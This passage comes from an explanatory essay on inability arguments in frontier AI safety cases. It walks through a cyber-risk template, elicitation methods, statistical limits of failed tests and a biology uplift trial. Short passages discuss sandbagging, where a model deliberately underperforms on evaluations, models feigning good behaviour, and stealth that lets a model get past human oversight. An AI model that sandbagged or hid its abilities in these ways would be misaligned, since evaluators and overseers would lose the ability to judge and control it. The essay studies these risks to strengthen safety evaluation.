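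Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) provide a small test of the idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges in four grades of difficulty. It solved both challenges in the lowest grade (100%), 4 of the 8 easy ones (50%), 4 of the 28 medium ones (14%) and 1 of the 12 hard ones (8%). Its success rate fell as difficulty rose, as the premise predicts. But a developer who had tested it only on the four easy challenges it failed would have wrongly concluded that it could not solve any of the hard ones.

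The premise is also unreliable when an attack has several steps and the attacker can do some of them alone. The attack succeeds if the attacker and the model can manage all the steps between them, but a test in which the model attempts the whole attack by itself only shows whether the model can manage them all. A model that is very good at finding unknown software flaws but bad at sending convincing emails would fail that test, yet it would be very useful to an attacker who writes good emails.

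Rodriguez and colleagues consider this kind of help the main danger of frontier AI in cyber security. Complex attacks have been out of most criminals' reach because some stages take so much skilled work (finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months), and AI could greatly reduce that work. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for the bottlenecks in typical attacks and test models on each one separately. A developer who relies on the easiest risk models could do the same, and would then need to assume much less about how abilities are correlated.

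The premise is reasonable for a model that does badly at everything, but doubtful for one with a few outstanding skills. AISI says more generally that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the danger thresholds, partly because a system might be unsafe even below them.

### Hard cases for the definition

Some models become dangerous only with tools or further training. If those tools are realistic, the model counts as capable, and evaluators should supply them during the tests. This requires a clear definition of the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind's claim covered the bare model or the model with its tools and long-term memory.

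Later improvements are harder to deal with, so Clymer and colleagues add a premise that the model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use. They imagine a system that could not help to make biological weapons until it had learned from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. The developer can leave a margin for such changes, or watch for them and withdraw the model in time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on Google DeepMind's case, leaves this problem open. One serious defeater it lists is that tools, memory and accumulated context could give a model stealth it lacked when tested. It says many such defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument used alone.

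Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) conclude in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time is inadequate, because attackers can also misuse combinations of models that are each safe individually. The definition can cover this if it counts any other model the attacker could obtain as a realistic tool. It is harder to know what large groups of models could do. Clymer and colleagues suggest that many AI systems sharing insights might develop a biological weapon that none could develop alone, and doubt that standard tests are practical for thousands of systems at once.

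A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can copy and improve it. In principle, an inability argument holds up better than a control argument in this situation because it doesn't rely on restrictions. But the developer can no longer withdraw the model if the argument fails. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for a published model therefore needs more foresight. In effect, the claim has to cover every model that somebody could realistically build from the published one. With enough extra training, almost any model could become dangerous, so the developer should state how much extra training the claim allows for.

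Harm can also come from many small acts. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled one, so a model that only saves time provides none. Suppose that one fraudulent email in 2,000 succeeds. A criminal who writes 50 a day succeeds about once every 40 days. With a model that writes 50,000 emails a day of the same quality, the criminal succeeds about 25 times a day without becoming more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues call this "throughput uplift", and in early 2025 they thought that AI mostly helped attackers in this way. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for a broader definition of uplift. Until a template includes a broader definition, a developer can satisfy its inability argument and still release a model that greatly increases crime.

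Some capabilities are dangerous only in expert hands. A novice may be unable to follow a model's advice on attacking a power station, while a specialist could use it to save months of work. A test with novices would show no uplift, so the claim that "the model cannot do X" is incomplete until the developer says who is using the model. Each risk model in the template includes a threat actor, but the easiest risk models involve the least skilled attackers, and evidence about them is of little use for judging the risk from experts. Experts may also get more out of the model than the evaluators did, for instance by training it on private data.

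### Inability claims inside other arguments

Developers who rely on safeguards still need to show that the model or its users cannot do certain things. If a filter blocks dangerous answers, the developer must argue that users cannot get round it. Clymer and colleagues structure this argument as before, with proxy tasks, elicitation and a search for routes, but the harmful capability is now the ability to defeat the safeguard. AISI adds that a developer using safeguards against misuse must also argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

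Inability and control arguments can be hard to tell apart. Google DeepMind called its argument about scheming an inability argument, but it assumed that human oversight would stop anyone without exceptional stealth. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out that this assumption makes it look more like a control argument. They are right under the strict definition, because the conclusion would not follow without the oversight.

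*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) observes that inability and control arguments both require a model's capabilities to stay below some threshold, and predicts that both will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Developers would then have to argue that the model is trustworthy. But some trustworthiness arguments also contain an inability claim. Clymer and colleagues describe one in which the developer argues that a model is not just pretending to be well behaved, because it lacks the reasoning ability and the knowledge of its own situation needed to pretend.

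## The British cyber inability template, step by step

The Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI published the British cyber template in November 2024. Goemans and colleagues drew it in CAE because they thought its visual syntax was simpler than GSN's and wanted newcomers to be able to follow it. They chose cyber attacks because researchers already understood the near-term risk fairly well. The template is meant for deciding whether to release a model, not for earlier decisions such as whether to train it.

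In each node's label, C stands for claim, E for evidence and D for defeater, and the first digit gives the level. A label ending in x marks a side-claim, the template's name for a side-warrant. Goemans and colleagues propose evidence or further argument for five of the eight side-claims and leave the other three as assumptions.

The worked example below follows one risk model from top to bottom. In it, an AI system helps an amateur with some technical skill to attack critical national infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply. The company, its AI system and all the scores are invented.

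### From overall safety to cyber risk

The top node is the objective of a complete safety case, that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The template sets no numerical threshold for unacceptable risk, on the grounds that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably and that a number would suggest more rigour than test results can provide. It also leaves out the system's benefits, because somebody outside the safety case has to weigh them against the risk and decide how much risk is acceptable.

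The next level divides risk by domain. C1.1 covers cyber attacks, and other claims cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and loss of human control. The side-claim C1.x is that the list includes every major domain and that risks that are acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. The second part can easily fail, since a system could be just inside the limit in each of five domains but well outside it overall. As evidence, Goemans and colleagues suggest standard hazard analyses and assessments by outsiders, including governments. They include these levels only to show where the template would fit, and develop only C1.1.

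### Known attacks and new ones

C1.1 rests on two claims. C2.1 is that the system would give attackers no uplift in conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. C2.2 is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Evaluators can list the conventional attacks and test the system on them, but they cannot design a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on the company to watch for novel attacks after release, and asks for three kinds of evidence:

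- E2.1: adequate monitoring of the system, its users and the wider threat. The company would probably need help from specialist firms, government agencies and groups that share intelligence about attacks.
- E2.2: a written procedure for revising the safety case when monitoring turns up a new risk.
- E2.3: an emergency procedure for taking the system offline quickly.

The template lists two defeaters without answering either. New attacks could cause harm before anyone notices and responds, especially if people are running their own copies of a published model (D2.1). Developers also have strong commercial reasons not to shut a model down (D2.2). In 2024 the authors knew of no language model whose release had led to a novel attack, and they called the prospect speculative.

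C2.x, the first bare assumption, is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every relevant attack. Goemans and colleagues regard this as logically true because the two are opposites. But their appendix defines conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. An attack that researchers have described in print but no criminal has tried fits neither definition, because its method is known but not currently observed. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would cover such attacks, but the company would then have no tests for them and would have to rely on monitoring.

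### Choosing the risk models

C2.1 depends on a set of risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a harm vector and a target. Threat actors fall into seven ranked tiers. The harm vectors include finding and exploiting software flaws, writing malicious software, and spear phishing (fraud that uses personal details about the victim). The targets range from ordinary organisations to heavily defended infrastructure.

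| Tier | Description | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No coding or security skills, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill but little or no knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years of professional experience, or an opportunistic criminal | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
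| Cybersecurity practitioner | Three to ten years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | No definition in the appendix | None stated |
| Moderately resourced nation state | Many specialists; includes commercial intrusion companies | Up to $1m–$10m, several months |
| Well-resourced nation state | Experts in every part of the field, with state infrastructure | Up to $10m–$1bn, years |

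The company must evaluate at least the easiest risk models and justify its selection (C3.x), for example by citing recognised research or having outsiders check its work (E3.1). The defeater is that governments keep some attack methods secret (D3.1). Working with the national cyber security authority may help address this.

The worked example uses the claim (C3.1) that the system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. "Uplift" here means raising the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher.

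### The two test suites

Evaluators can't test an AI system by having it attack a real power station, so they use Capture-The-Flag challenges as proxy tasks. In these challenges, the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. Grading is automatic because the player either finds the string or doesn't, and designers can make the challenges as hard as they like.

C4.1 concerns a suite of discovery tasks. In the easiest, the system gets a short description of a known flaw and has to find it in the code. Harder tasks involve flaws that existing software tools can detect, and the hardest involve complex new flaws that those tools would miss. C4.2 concerns a suite of exploitation tasks, including attacks on websites and operating systems. For each suite, the evaluators set a score corresponding to each tier of attacker.

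In the example, each suite has 50 tasks. The company pays technical non-experts and apprentices to attempt them using only internet search. The apprentices solve an average of 20 discovery tasks (40%) and 15 exploitation tasks (30%), and the company uses these averages as its thresholds.

Claim C4.x, that the tasks and thresholds are adequate, is divided into two claims at the next level. C5.1 is that the tasks are good indicators of the help the system could give against real infrastructure. C5.2 is that the thresholds match what people in each tier can do. The evidence (E5.1 and E5.2) consists of experiments like the one above and experts' estimates. The company could also test how accurately people predict whether a model's results will carry over to new conditions.

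One defeater is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks the system does badly on (D5.1). Outside validation could help prevent this. Another is that combined scores may not reflect everything the system could do in practice (D5.2). For instance, a system that solved only the ten hardest discovery tasks would score 20%, half the apprentices' average, even though it could find flaws that no apprentice could.

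C5.x, the second bare assumption, is that nothing else about the proxy tasks matters.

### Running the tests

The paper describes three ways of running the tests. In a fully automated evaluation, the system works alone. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person can give it hints or adjust its tools. A human uplift study is a randomised trial in which people attempt the tasks with or without the system's help.

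Uplift studies show directly whether a system makes attacks possible for less skilled people, but they are expensive and difficult to do well. Automated tests cover the danger that a technically skilled person could build an agent (a program that lets the system plan and act by itself) that might achieve more than the person could by chatting with the system. The company has to show that it has chosen the right setups for the risk model (C6.x), using expert advice (E6.1).

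The invented results are as follows.

| Who attempted the tasks | Discovery suite | Exploitation suite |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-experts with internet search | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Cybersecurity apprentices with internet search | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| The AI system with a human overseer | 9 of 50 (18%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Technical non-experts using the AI system | 11 of 50 (22%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

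C7.1 states a test result, for example that the system scored no higher than the apprentices on the discovery suite. A second reviewer checks for mistakes in running or interpreting the test (E7.1). The system more than doubled the non-experts' scores on both suites, but those scores are still below apprentice level, so the company can conclude that the system provides no uplift.

### Two ways to miss a capability

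The company must also show that its evaluators brought out what the system can do (C7.x). Goemans and colleagues consider two ways evaluators could fail to do this. C8.1 rules out "prosaic underelicitation", in which the evaluators don't try hard enough, and C8.2 rules out sandbagging, in which the system deliberately does badly.

For C8.1, evaluators should do at least what the threat actor in the risk model could foreseeably do, so a data analyst with $1,000 calls for less work than a foreign intelligence service. At the most demanding standard, evaluators use the best methods known at the time. They refine their prompts, add tools such as a web browser, and train the system further on examples of successful attacks. They repeat this on a set of practice tasks until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little improvement. In the example, the system's first discovery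 score is 10%, better prompts and tools raise it to 16%, further training raises it to 18%, and another round adds nothing.

To support claim C8.1, the company should keep a full record of this work for independent review and show that it followed outside guidelines (E8.1). It should also follow public leaderboards and developers' forums to learn which methods work on similar models (E8.2). Successful further training is more evidence that the effort was adequate (E8.3).

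People who discover better methods may keep them secret (D8.1), and a nation state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the system on (D8.2). The template's proposed remedy for both is to set low thresholds, so that some improvement after release would not make the system dangerous.

The evidence against sandbagging also comes from further training. Goemans and colleagues argue that a system could not go on hiding an ability through such training unless its capabilities had suddenly jumped (D8.3). Developers could look for jumps by tracking how capabilities grow from one model to the next. Further training can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as poorly suited training examples. They label this doubt D8.2, the same label they use for the unrelated doubt about a nation state's private data. They judged the frontier models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

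C8.x, the last bare assumption, is that there is no other important cause of under-elicitation.

### The same branch in GSN

The list below redraws this branch with the invented discovery scores and omits strategies, as GSN allows. As before, G stands for goal, Sn for solution, C for context and A for assumption. The labels in brackets are the template's own, and C6.n stands for any claim about a single evaluation setup. "Undeveloped" means the list does not follow that branch further.

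- G1: The AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. (C1.1)
  - C1: Release through the company's own website, without published weights
  - A1: Every relevant cyber attack is either conventional or novel. (C2.x)
  - G2: The system poses no risk of novel attacks. (C2.2, undeveloped)
  - G3: Even without safeguards, the system gives attackers no uplift in conventional attacks. (C2.1)
    - C2: Definitions of uplift and the seven tiers
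    - G4: The company has chosen an adequate set of risk models. (C3.x)
      - Sn1: Outside review of the risk models (E3.1)
    - G5: The system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. (C3.1)
      - G6: The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level on the discovery suite. (C4.1)
        - G7: The company has chosen adequate evaluation setups. (C6.x)
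          - Sn2: Expert advice on the setups (E6.1)
        - G8: The system stays below apprentice level in automated tests with a human overseer. (C6.n)
          - G9: The system's score of 18% was no higher than the apprentices' 40%. (C7.1)
            - Sn3: Reviewed test results (E7.1)
          - G10: The evaluators did not under-elicit the system. (C7.x)
            - A2: Lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-elicitation. (C8.x)
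            - G11: The evaluators made enough effort. (C8.1)
              - Sn4: Record of the elicitation work (E8.1)
              - Sn5: Survey of methods in use elsewhere (E8.2)
              - Sn6: Results of further training (E8.3)
            - G12: The system did not sandbag. (C8.2)
              - Sn6: Results of further training (E8.3)
        - G13: Technical non-experts using the system stay below apprentice level. (C6.n, undeveloped)
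      - G14: The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level on the exploitation suite. (C4.2, undeveloped)
      - G15: The tasks and thresholds are adequate. (C4.x)
        - A3: Nothing else about the proxy tasks matters. (C5.x)
        - G16: The tasks are good indicators of the help the system could give against real infrastructure. (C5.1)
          - Sn7: Expert assessment of the tasks (E5.1)
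        - G17: The thresholds match the real abilities of each tier. (C5.2)
          - Sn8: Baseline experiment (E5.2)

### Problems that the redrawing exposes

A reviewer can start with the three bare assumptions, now A1 to A3. A2 is doubtful because somebody could invent a much better way of prompting the system a month after release. The test would then have missed a capability, even though the evaluators could not have foreseen the new method and the system was not hiding anything. A3 is doubtful because the result also depends on how many attempts the system gets at each task, which is neither a choice of task nor a threshold.

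The template's definitions also conflict. In GSN, nothing beneath a context may contradict it, and C2 defines uplift as making someone equivalent to a higher tier. But in the template's diagram, which Barrett and colleagues quote, C7.1 says only that the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline. A system that scored exactly 40%, the same as the apprentices, would therefore satisfy G9 despite being as good as an apprentice. The company should set its threshold some way below the apprentices' score.

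G5 depends on both G6 and G14, so it is unsupported if either is false. Yet Goemans and colleagues write that the tasks are adequate if failure on "either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. A system that scored 18% on discovery and 60% on exploitation would fail the diagram's test but pass the one in the text. The diagram's test is safer, because an attacker can look up known flaws in public databases and needs help only with exploiting them.

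There is also a gap between G8, which covers the system with a professional evaluator helping it, and G6, which covers an amateur using the system. The company needs another goal stating that amateurs would achieve no more with the system than the evaluators did. The invented scores contradict that goal, since the non-experts reached 22% with the system and the evaluators only 18%. People add their own abilities to the system's, so the template would be stronger if it required an uplift study for every risk model that involves a human attacker.

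Finally, several goals sit directly above evidence that does not obviously establish them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends that the goal directly above a solution state what the evidence shows. G9 does this, but G4, G7 and G16 conclude that something is adequate based on an expert's opinion. Under G16, for example, the company could add the goal "Four of the five experts judged that anyone able to attack a water company would solve most of these tasks", which would let a reviewer ask what the fifth expert thought.

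### The York objection

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York make a similar complaint about C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. They point out that the template gives evidence for this claim but no argument linking the two. In their view, this omits a core part of safety case notation, the argument that explains how the evidence justifies the claim.

This is too strict as a point about notation, because the argument node is optional in Adelard's basic CAE and GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to a solution.

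The stricter form of CAE with standard blocks gives York more support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which influenced the cyber template, admits that it often leaves out side-claims for brevity, but says that a real case would have to state and justify them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives an example in which a claim about reliability rests directly on a test report. The remedy is to use the test report only to support the claim that the system passed a certain number of tests, and to add a separate argument for why passing them makes the system reliable.

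Applying the same remedy to C2.2 reveals a large gap between the claim and its evidence. The evidence could support claims that the company watches for new attacks, has a procedure for revising its safety case and can switch the system off. None of these means that the system poses no risk. Monitoring can only detect an attack that has already begun. At best, the evidence supports the weaker claim that the company would notice a new kind of attack and stop it before it did unacceptable harm.

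Barrett and colleagues built a version of the missing argument, using made-up figures and without claiming that it was strong. It has two main parts:

1. The company can detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on detecting every such attack within one day, revising the safety case, and shutting the system down within a day of finding that the top claim no longer holds. A side-claim adds that these steps follow one another without delay.
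2. A novel attack that uses AI will do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. The reason is that no novel attack in the past did more than that in the seven days after its detection.

Writing the argument out makes it much easier to criticise. Barrett and colleagues thought the doubt about detecting attacks within a day would probably stand, since attackers sometimes exploit flaws for long periods without anyone noticing. They also mention evidence that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The second part is also weak, because it counts only the damage after detection and relies on what attackers did without AI to predict what they will do with it.

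They also found a problem that better evidence might not solve. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, somebody has to assess the risk of an attack that it misses. But the company relies on monitoring because it can't foresee these attacks, so it has little basis for assessing that risk. They suggest arguing instead that society could withstand such an attack and recover from it.

York's criticism is therefore substantively right, and it could have gone further. Goemans and colleagues define a safeguard as any technical or social mechanism designed to prevent, reduce or manage the risks of releasing the system. Monitoring and emergency shutdown both fit that definition. C2.1 is an inability claim because it holds "even absent safeguards", but C2.2 depends on safeguards and is closer to a control argument. A company using the template could truthfully say that its system had failed the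 tests for known attacks, but it would be asking readers to trust the company's ability to respond to new kinds of attack.

### Limits that the authors accept

Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept and say that some of its claims could be false. They acknowledge that the claims are binary, which implies that a supported claim is certainly true. They suggest giving each claim a probability instead, and Barrett and colleagues have since tried this.

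They consider the human baselines weak because people in a study may lack a criminal's motivation and face different practical constraints. They also say that the shortage of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability case less credible. Weak baselines could make the example misleading in either direction. If the apprentices were bored and motivated ones would solve 60% of the discovery tasks, the 40% threshold is stricter than it needs to be. But if determined criminals would get more out of the system than the paid non-experts did, the score of 22% is too low and the company has underestimated the danger.

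The template also assumes a human attacker who uses the system as a tool. It has no risk model for a system that attacks on its own initiative. The 2024 paper called that possibility speculative and left it to later research.

"Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument" describes the difficulty of proving completeness as perhaps the central problem for safety cases of this kind. Frontier models can do so many things that nobody can show that a list of risk models or evaluation setups is complete. The paper suggests studying how to combine several inadequate pieces of evidence into an adequate whole, and how to update a safety case as new evidence arrives. It also has no systematic way to address its eight defeaters or decide which matter most.

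The AI Security Institute adds that the template sets no threshold for acceptable risk, and that a full safety case would have to cover the company, including its safety culture and staff training, as well as the model. It invited companies to try the template on real systems.

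## What evidence can show that a model lacks a capability

If a model finds a software flaw during a test, it can find flaws of that kind. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have given it a poor prompt, too little time or a broken copy of the software. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success as a lower bound, because the model can do at least that much. An inability argument requires an upper bound, which is a limit on what the model can do.

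The notation in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) helps to state the problem exactly. There, the expected success rate of a model M is

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B)

where π is the procedure the model follows, D the kind of task, I the information it can see, E the environment it works in, H the software that connects it to its tools, and B its budget of computation. A measured score estimates A for one set of these conditions. The inability claim is that A stays below a danger threshold for every set of conditions that a realistic attacker could arrange. Evaluators can only try a few, so they need some reason to think that the untried ones would not help an attacker much more.

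### Automated tests

The easiest evidence to collect comes from automated tests, some of which are sets of questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. A model that scored far below them would probably be a poor guide to laboratory work because it would not know the basic facts. But AISI reports that frontier models now far surpass PhD-level expertise in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. Once a model beats the experts, the questions can no longer support an inability argument. The developer then has to argue that the model lacks some other skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, and test that skill separately.

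In other tests the model works as an agent. AISI mostly reports these results as "pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in k attempts. This suits an inability argument better than an average score does, because a task solved once in ten attempts counts as solved. However, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that pass rates don't show how the model attempted a task, and that agent tests depend on a lot of software that may have bugs. A single missing program can make a task impossible, and the model then scores zero on it whatever its abilities.

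Mistakes in the instructions can also hide a capability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute misconfigured the prompt in some runs of one hacking test, so the agent wrongly treated the task as unsolvable within the rules. Failures in those runs would not have been evidence of inability. Evaluators can catch such errors by reading the transcripts and by checking that a person or another model can solve each task in the same set-up.

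Even a faultless test measures performance only on the tasks it includes. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its press release on AISI's first report on AI trends, the British government warned that the results came from controlled tests and did not assess real-world risk.

### The arithmetic of failed attempts

Suppose a model attempts a task 30 times and fails every time. Its true success rate p may be zero, but a model that succeeds 1% of the time would also fail all 30 attempts with a probability of 74%. If the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

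(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So 30 failures leave open a success rate of up to about 9.5% per attempt. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) And attackers can try more than once. At a rate of 9.5%, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.095)²⁰ ≈ 0.86

A model that has never succeeded in testing could, for all the evaluators know, still succeed for six out of seven attackers who each try 20 times. This upper bound falls slowly as the test gets longer.

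| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.26% | 5% |

Real tests are often near the top of this table. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. That is reasonable for comparing compute budgets, which was the paper's purpose, but a model that fails all five attempts might still succeed almost half the time.

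Pooling the tasks helps less than one might expect, because it only limits the average success rate. One of the test suites in that study has 71 hacking challenges, so five attempts at each make 355 runs. If all 355 failed, the same formula would put the average success rate below 0.9%. But suppose the model has no chance at 70 of the challenges and a 45% chance at the last one. Its average would be about 0.6%, and it would have a one in twenty chance of failing all 355 runs. An attacker using the model on a problem like that last challenge would succeed in almost half of their attempts.

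A developer should therefore compare the danger threshold with the upper bound rather than the observed score. If the limit is a 5% success rate per attempt, evaluators need 59 straight failures, so 30 are too few. The developer must also decide how many attempts an attacker can make. To keep the chance of any success below 5%, evaluators need about 58 straight failures for each of those attempts.

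AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that a long run on one of the institute's hacking tasks cost about $10 on average. The British cyber template allows its amateur attacker up to $1,000, enough for about 100 runs. To cover that many attempts, an evaluator would need 5,841 failed runs, which would cost about $58,000 for a single task or about $4 million for a suite of 71. Few evaluators will pay that, so most will have to use easier tasks and a wide margin of safety.

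The 86% figure is the highest the evidence allows, and the true figure may be far lower. It also assumes that attempts are independent. If the same defence stops every attack on a company, 20 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. The chance of success is higher than the formula suggests if the attacker learns from each failure.

### Larger budgets and better tools

This arithmetic doesn't help if the evaluators tested the model badly. As a shortcut, evaluators commonly capped the number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Until recently this did little harm, because most models stopped improving before they reached the cap. But AISI and Irregular, which runs its own private hacking tests, found that models released from November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI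 raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. A developer with a danger threshold of 20% would call that model safe after testing with the smaller budget and dangerous after testing with the larger one.

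McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and hacking. They raised the budgets to between 10 and 1,000 times the usual level. They also let the models replace older parts of their working record with a summary, so they could continue after filling their memory, and submit up to 999 answers. Repeated submissions improved performance on every set of tasks where the researchers studied them. Larger budgets helped a lot in hacking and advanced mathematics but hardly at all on a set of medical questions. The researchers chose these simple methods to find the least that a competent evaluator could achieve. A determined attacker could do better with tools built for a particular target.

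Small token budgets make models look less capable than they are, which is the worst kind of error for an inability argument. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person needs for the same task. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes the person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which include most serious attacks. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

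Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer who keeps the same token limit from year to year will underestimate each new model by more than the last.

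Further training can also bring out abilities that prompting misses, and the British template relies on it heavily, but it can create abilities too. In October 2026 AISI published a study of openly released protein models whose training data had been filtered to keep dangerous material out. The filtering worked and did little damage to other skills, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training. A test of such a model as released would correctly show that it lacked the capability, but someone could still add it later through further training.

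The nearest thing to an upper bound on the effort an evaluation needs is a plateau, where more computation no longer helps. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test itself can cause a plateau, such as through a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. An evaluator who finds a plateau should remove such limits and try again.

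The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026. The guide is meant for outside evaluators and builds on an American publication, NIST AI 800-2. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guide's four subjects: choosing objectives and tests, making results comparable, improving elicitation step by step, and running and recording the tests.

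Members of the network also published their own advice. The French institute recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and starting with light tests. This is good advice for inability arguments because a quick test can show that a model is dangerous, and more demanding work is needed only if it doesn't.

### Tests with a person helping

When an evaluator gives the model hints or repairs its tools during a test, the test measures what the model and that person can do together. If they still fail, the developer can rule out that the model needed only a little help to succeed, but someone with different skills might still have helped it succeed. For example, an evaluator who knows a lot about AI but little about power stations may never think of the hint an engineer would give.

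Success is also ambiguous, since the model may have succeeded mainly because of the hint. Evaluators can reduce this doubt by deciding in advance what form the help will take. McFadyen and colleagues did this with the smallest hint possible. In some runs the software confirmed only that it had saved the model's answer, and in others it reported whether the answer was right. The feedback made the most difference on tasks where the model could use it to guide a further search. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked, so a hacking test without feedback may understate the danger.

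### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public randomised trial of uplift in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

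The participants worked alone, using a harmless stand-in, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them written procedures or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which slightly favours the group without AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

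Nine successes are too few to show that the models gave no uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

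An inability argument needs a different test from the usual one. Before the trial, the developer should state the largest acceptable uplift, and claim inability only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. The main result of this trial would pass with a threefold limit but fail with a twofold one, even though the group with AI did slightly worse. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, assuming that AI truly makes no difference and that 6.6% of novices succeed without it.

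The other results suggest that AI did help a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

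After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less trust than the registered one because it was chosen after the fact, but it uses much more of the data. The best reading is probably that AI gives a modest uplift rather than none.

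Other people might have got more out of the models. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, though more skilful use might have helped. The models also date from mid-2025. But participants did not face some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

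### Expert judgement and capability trends

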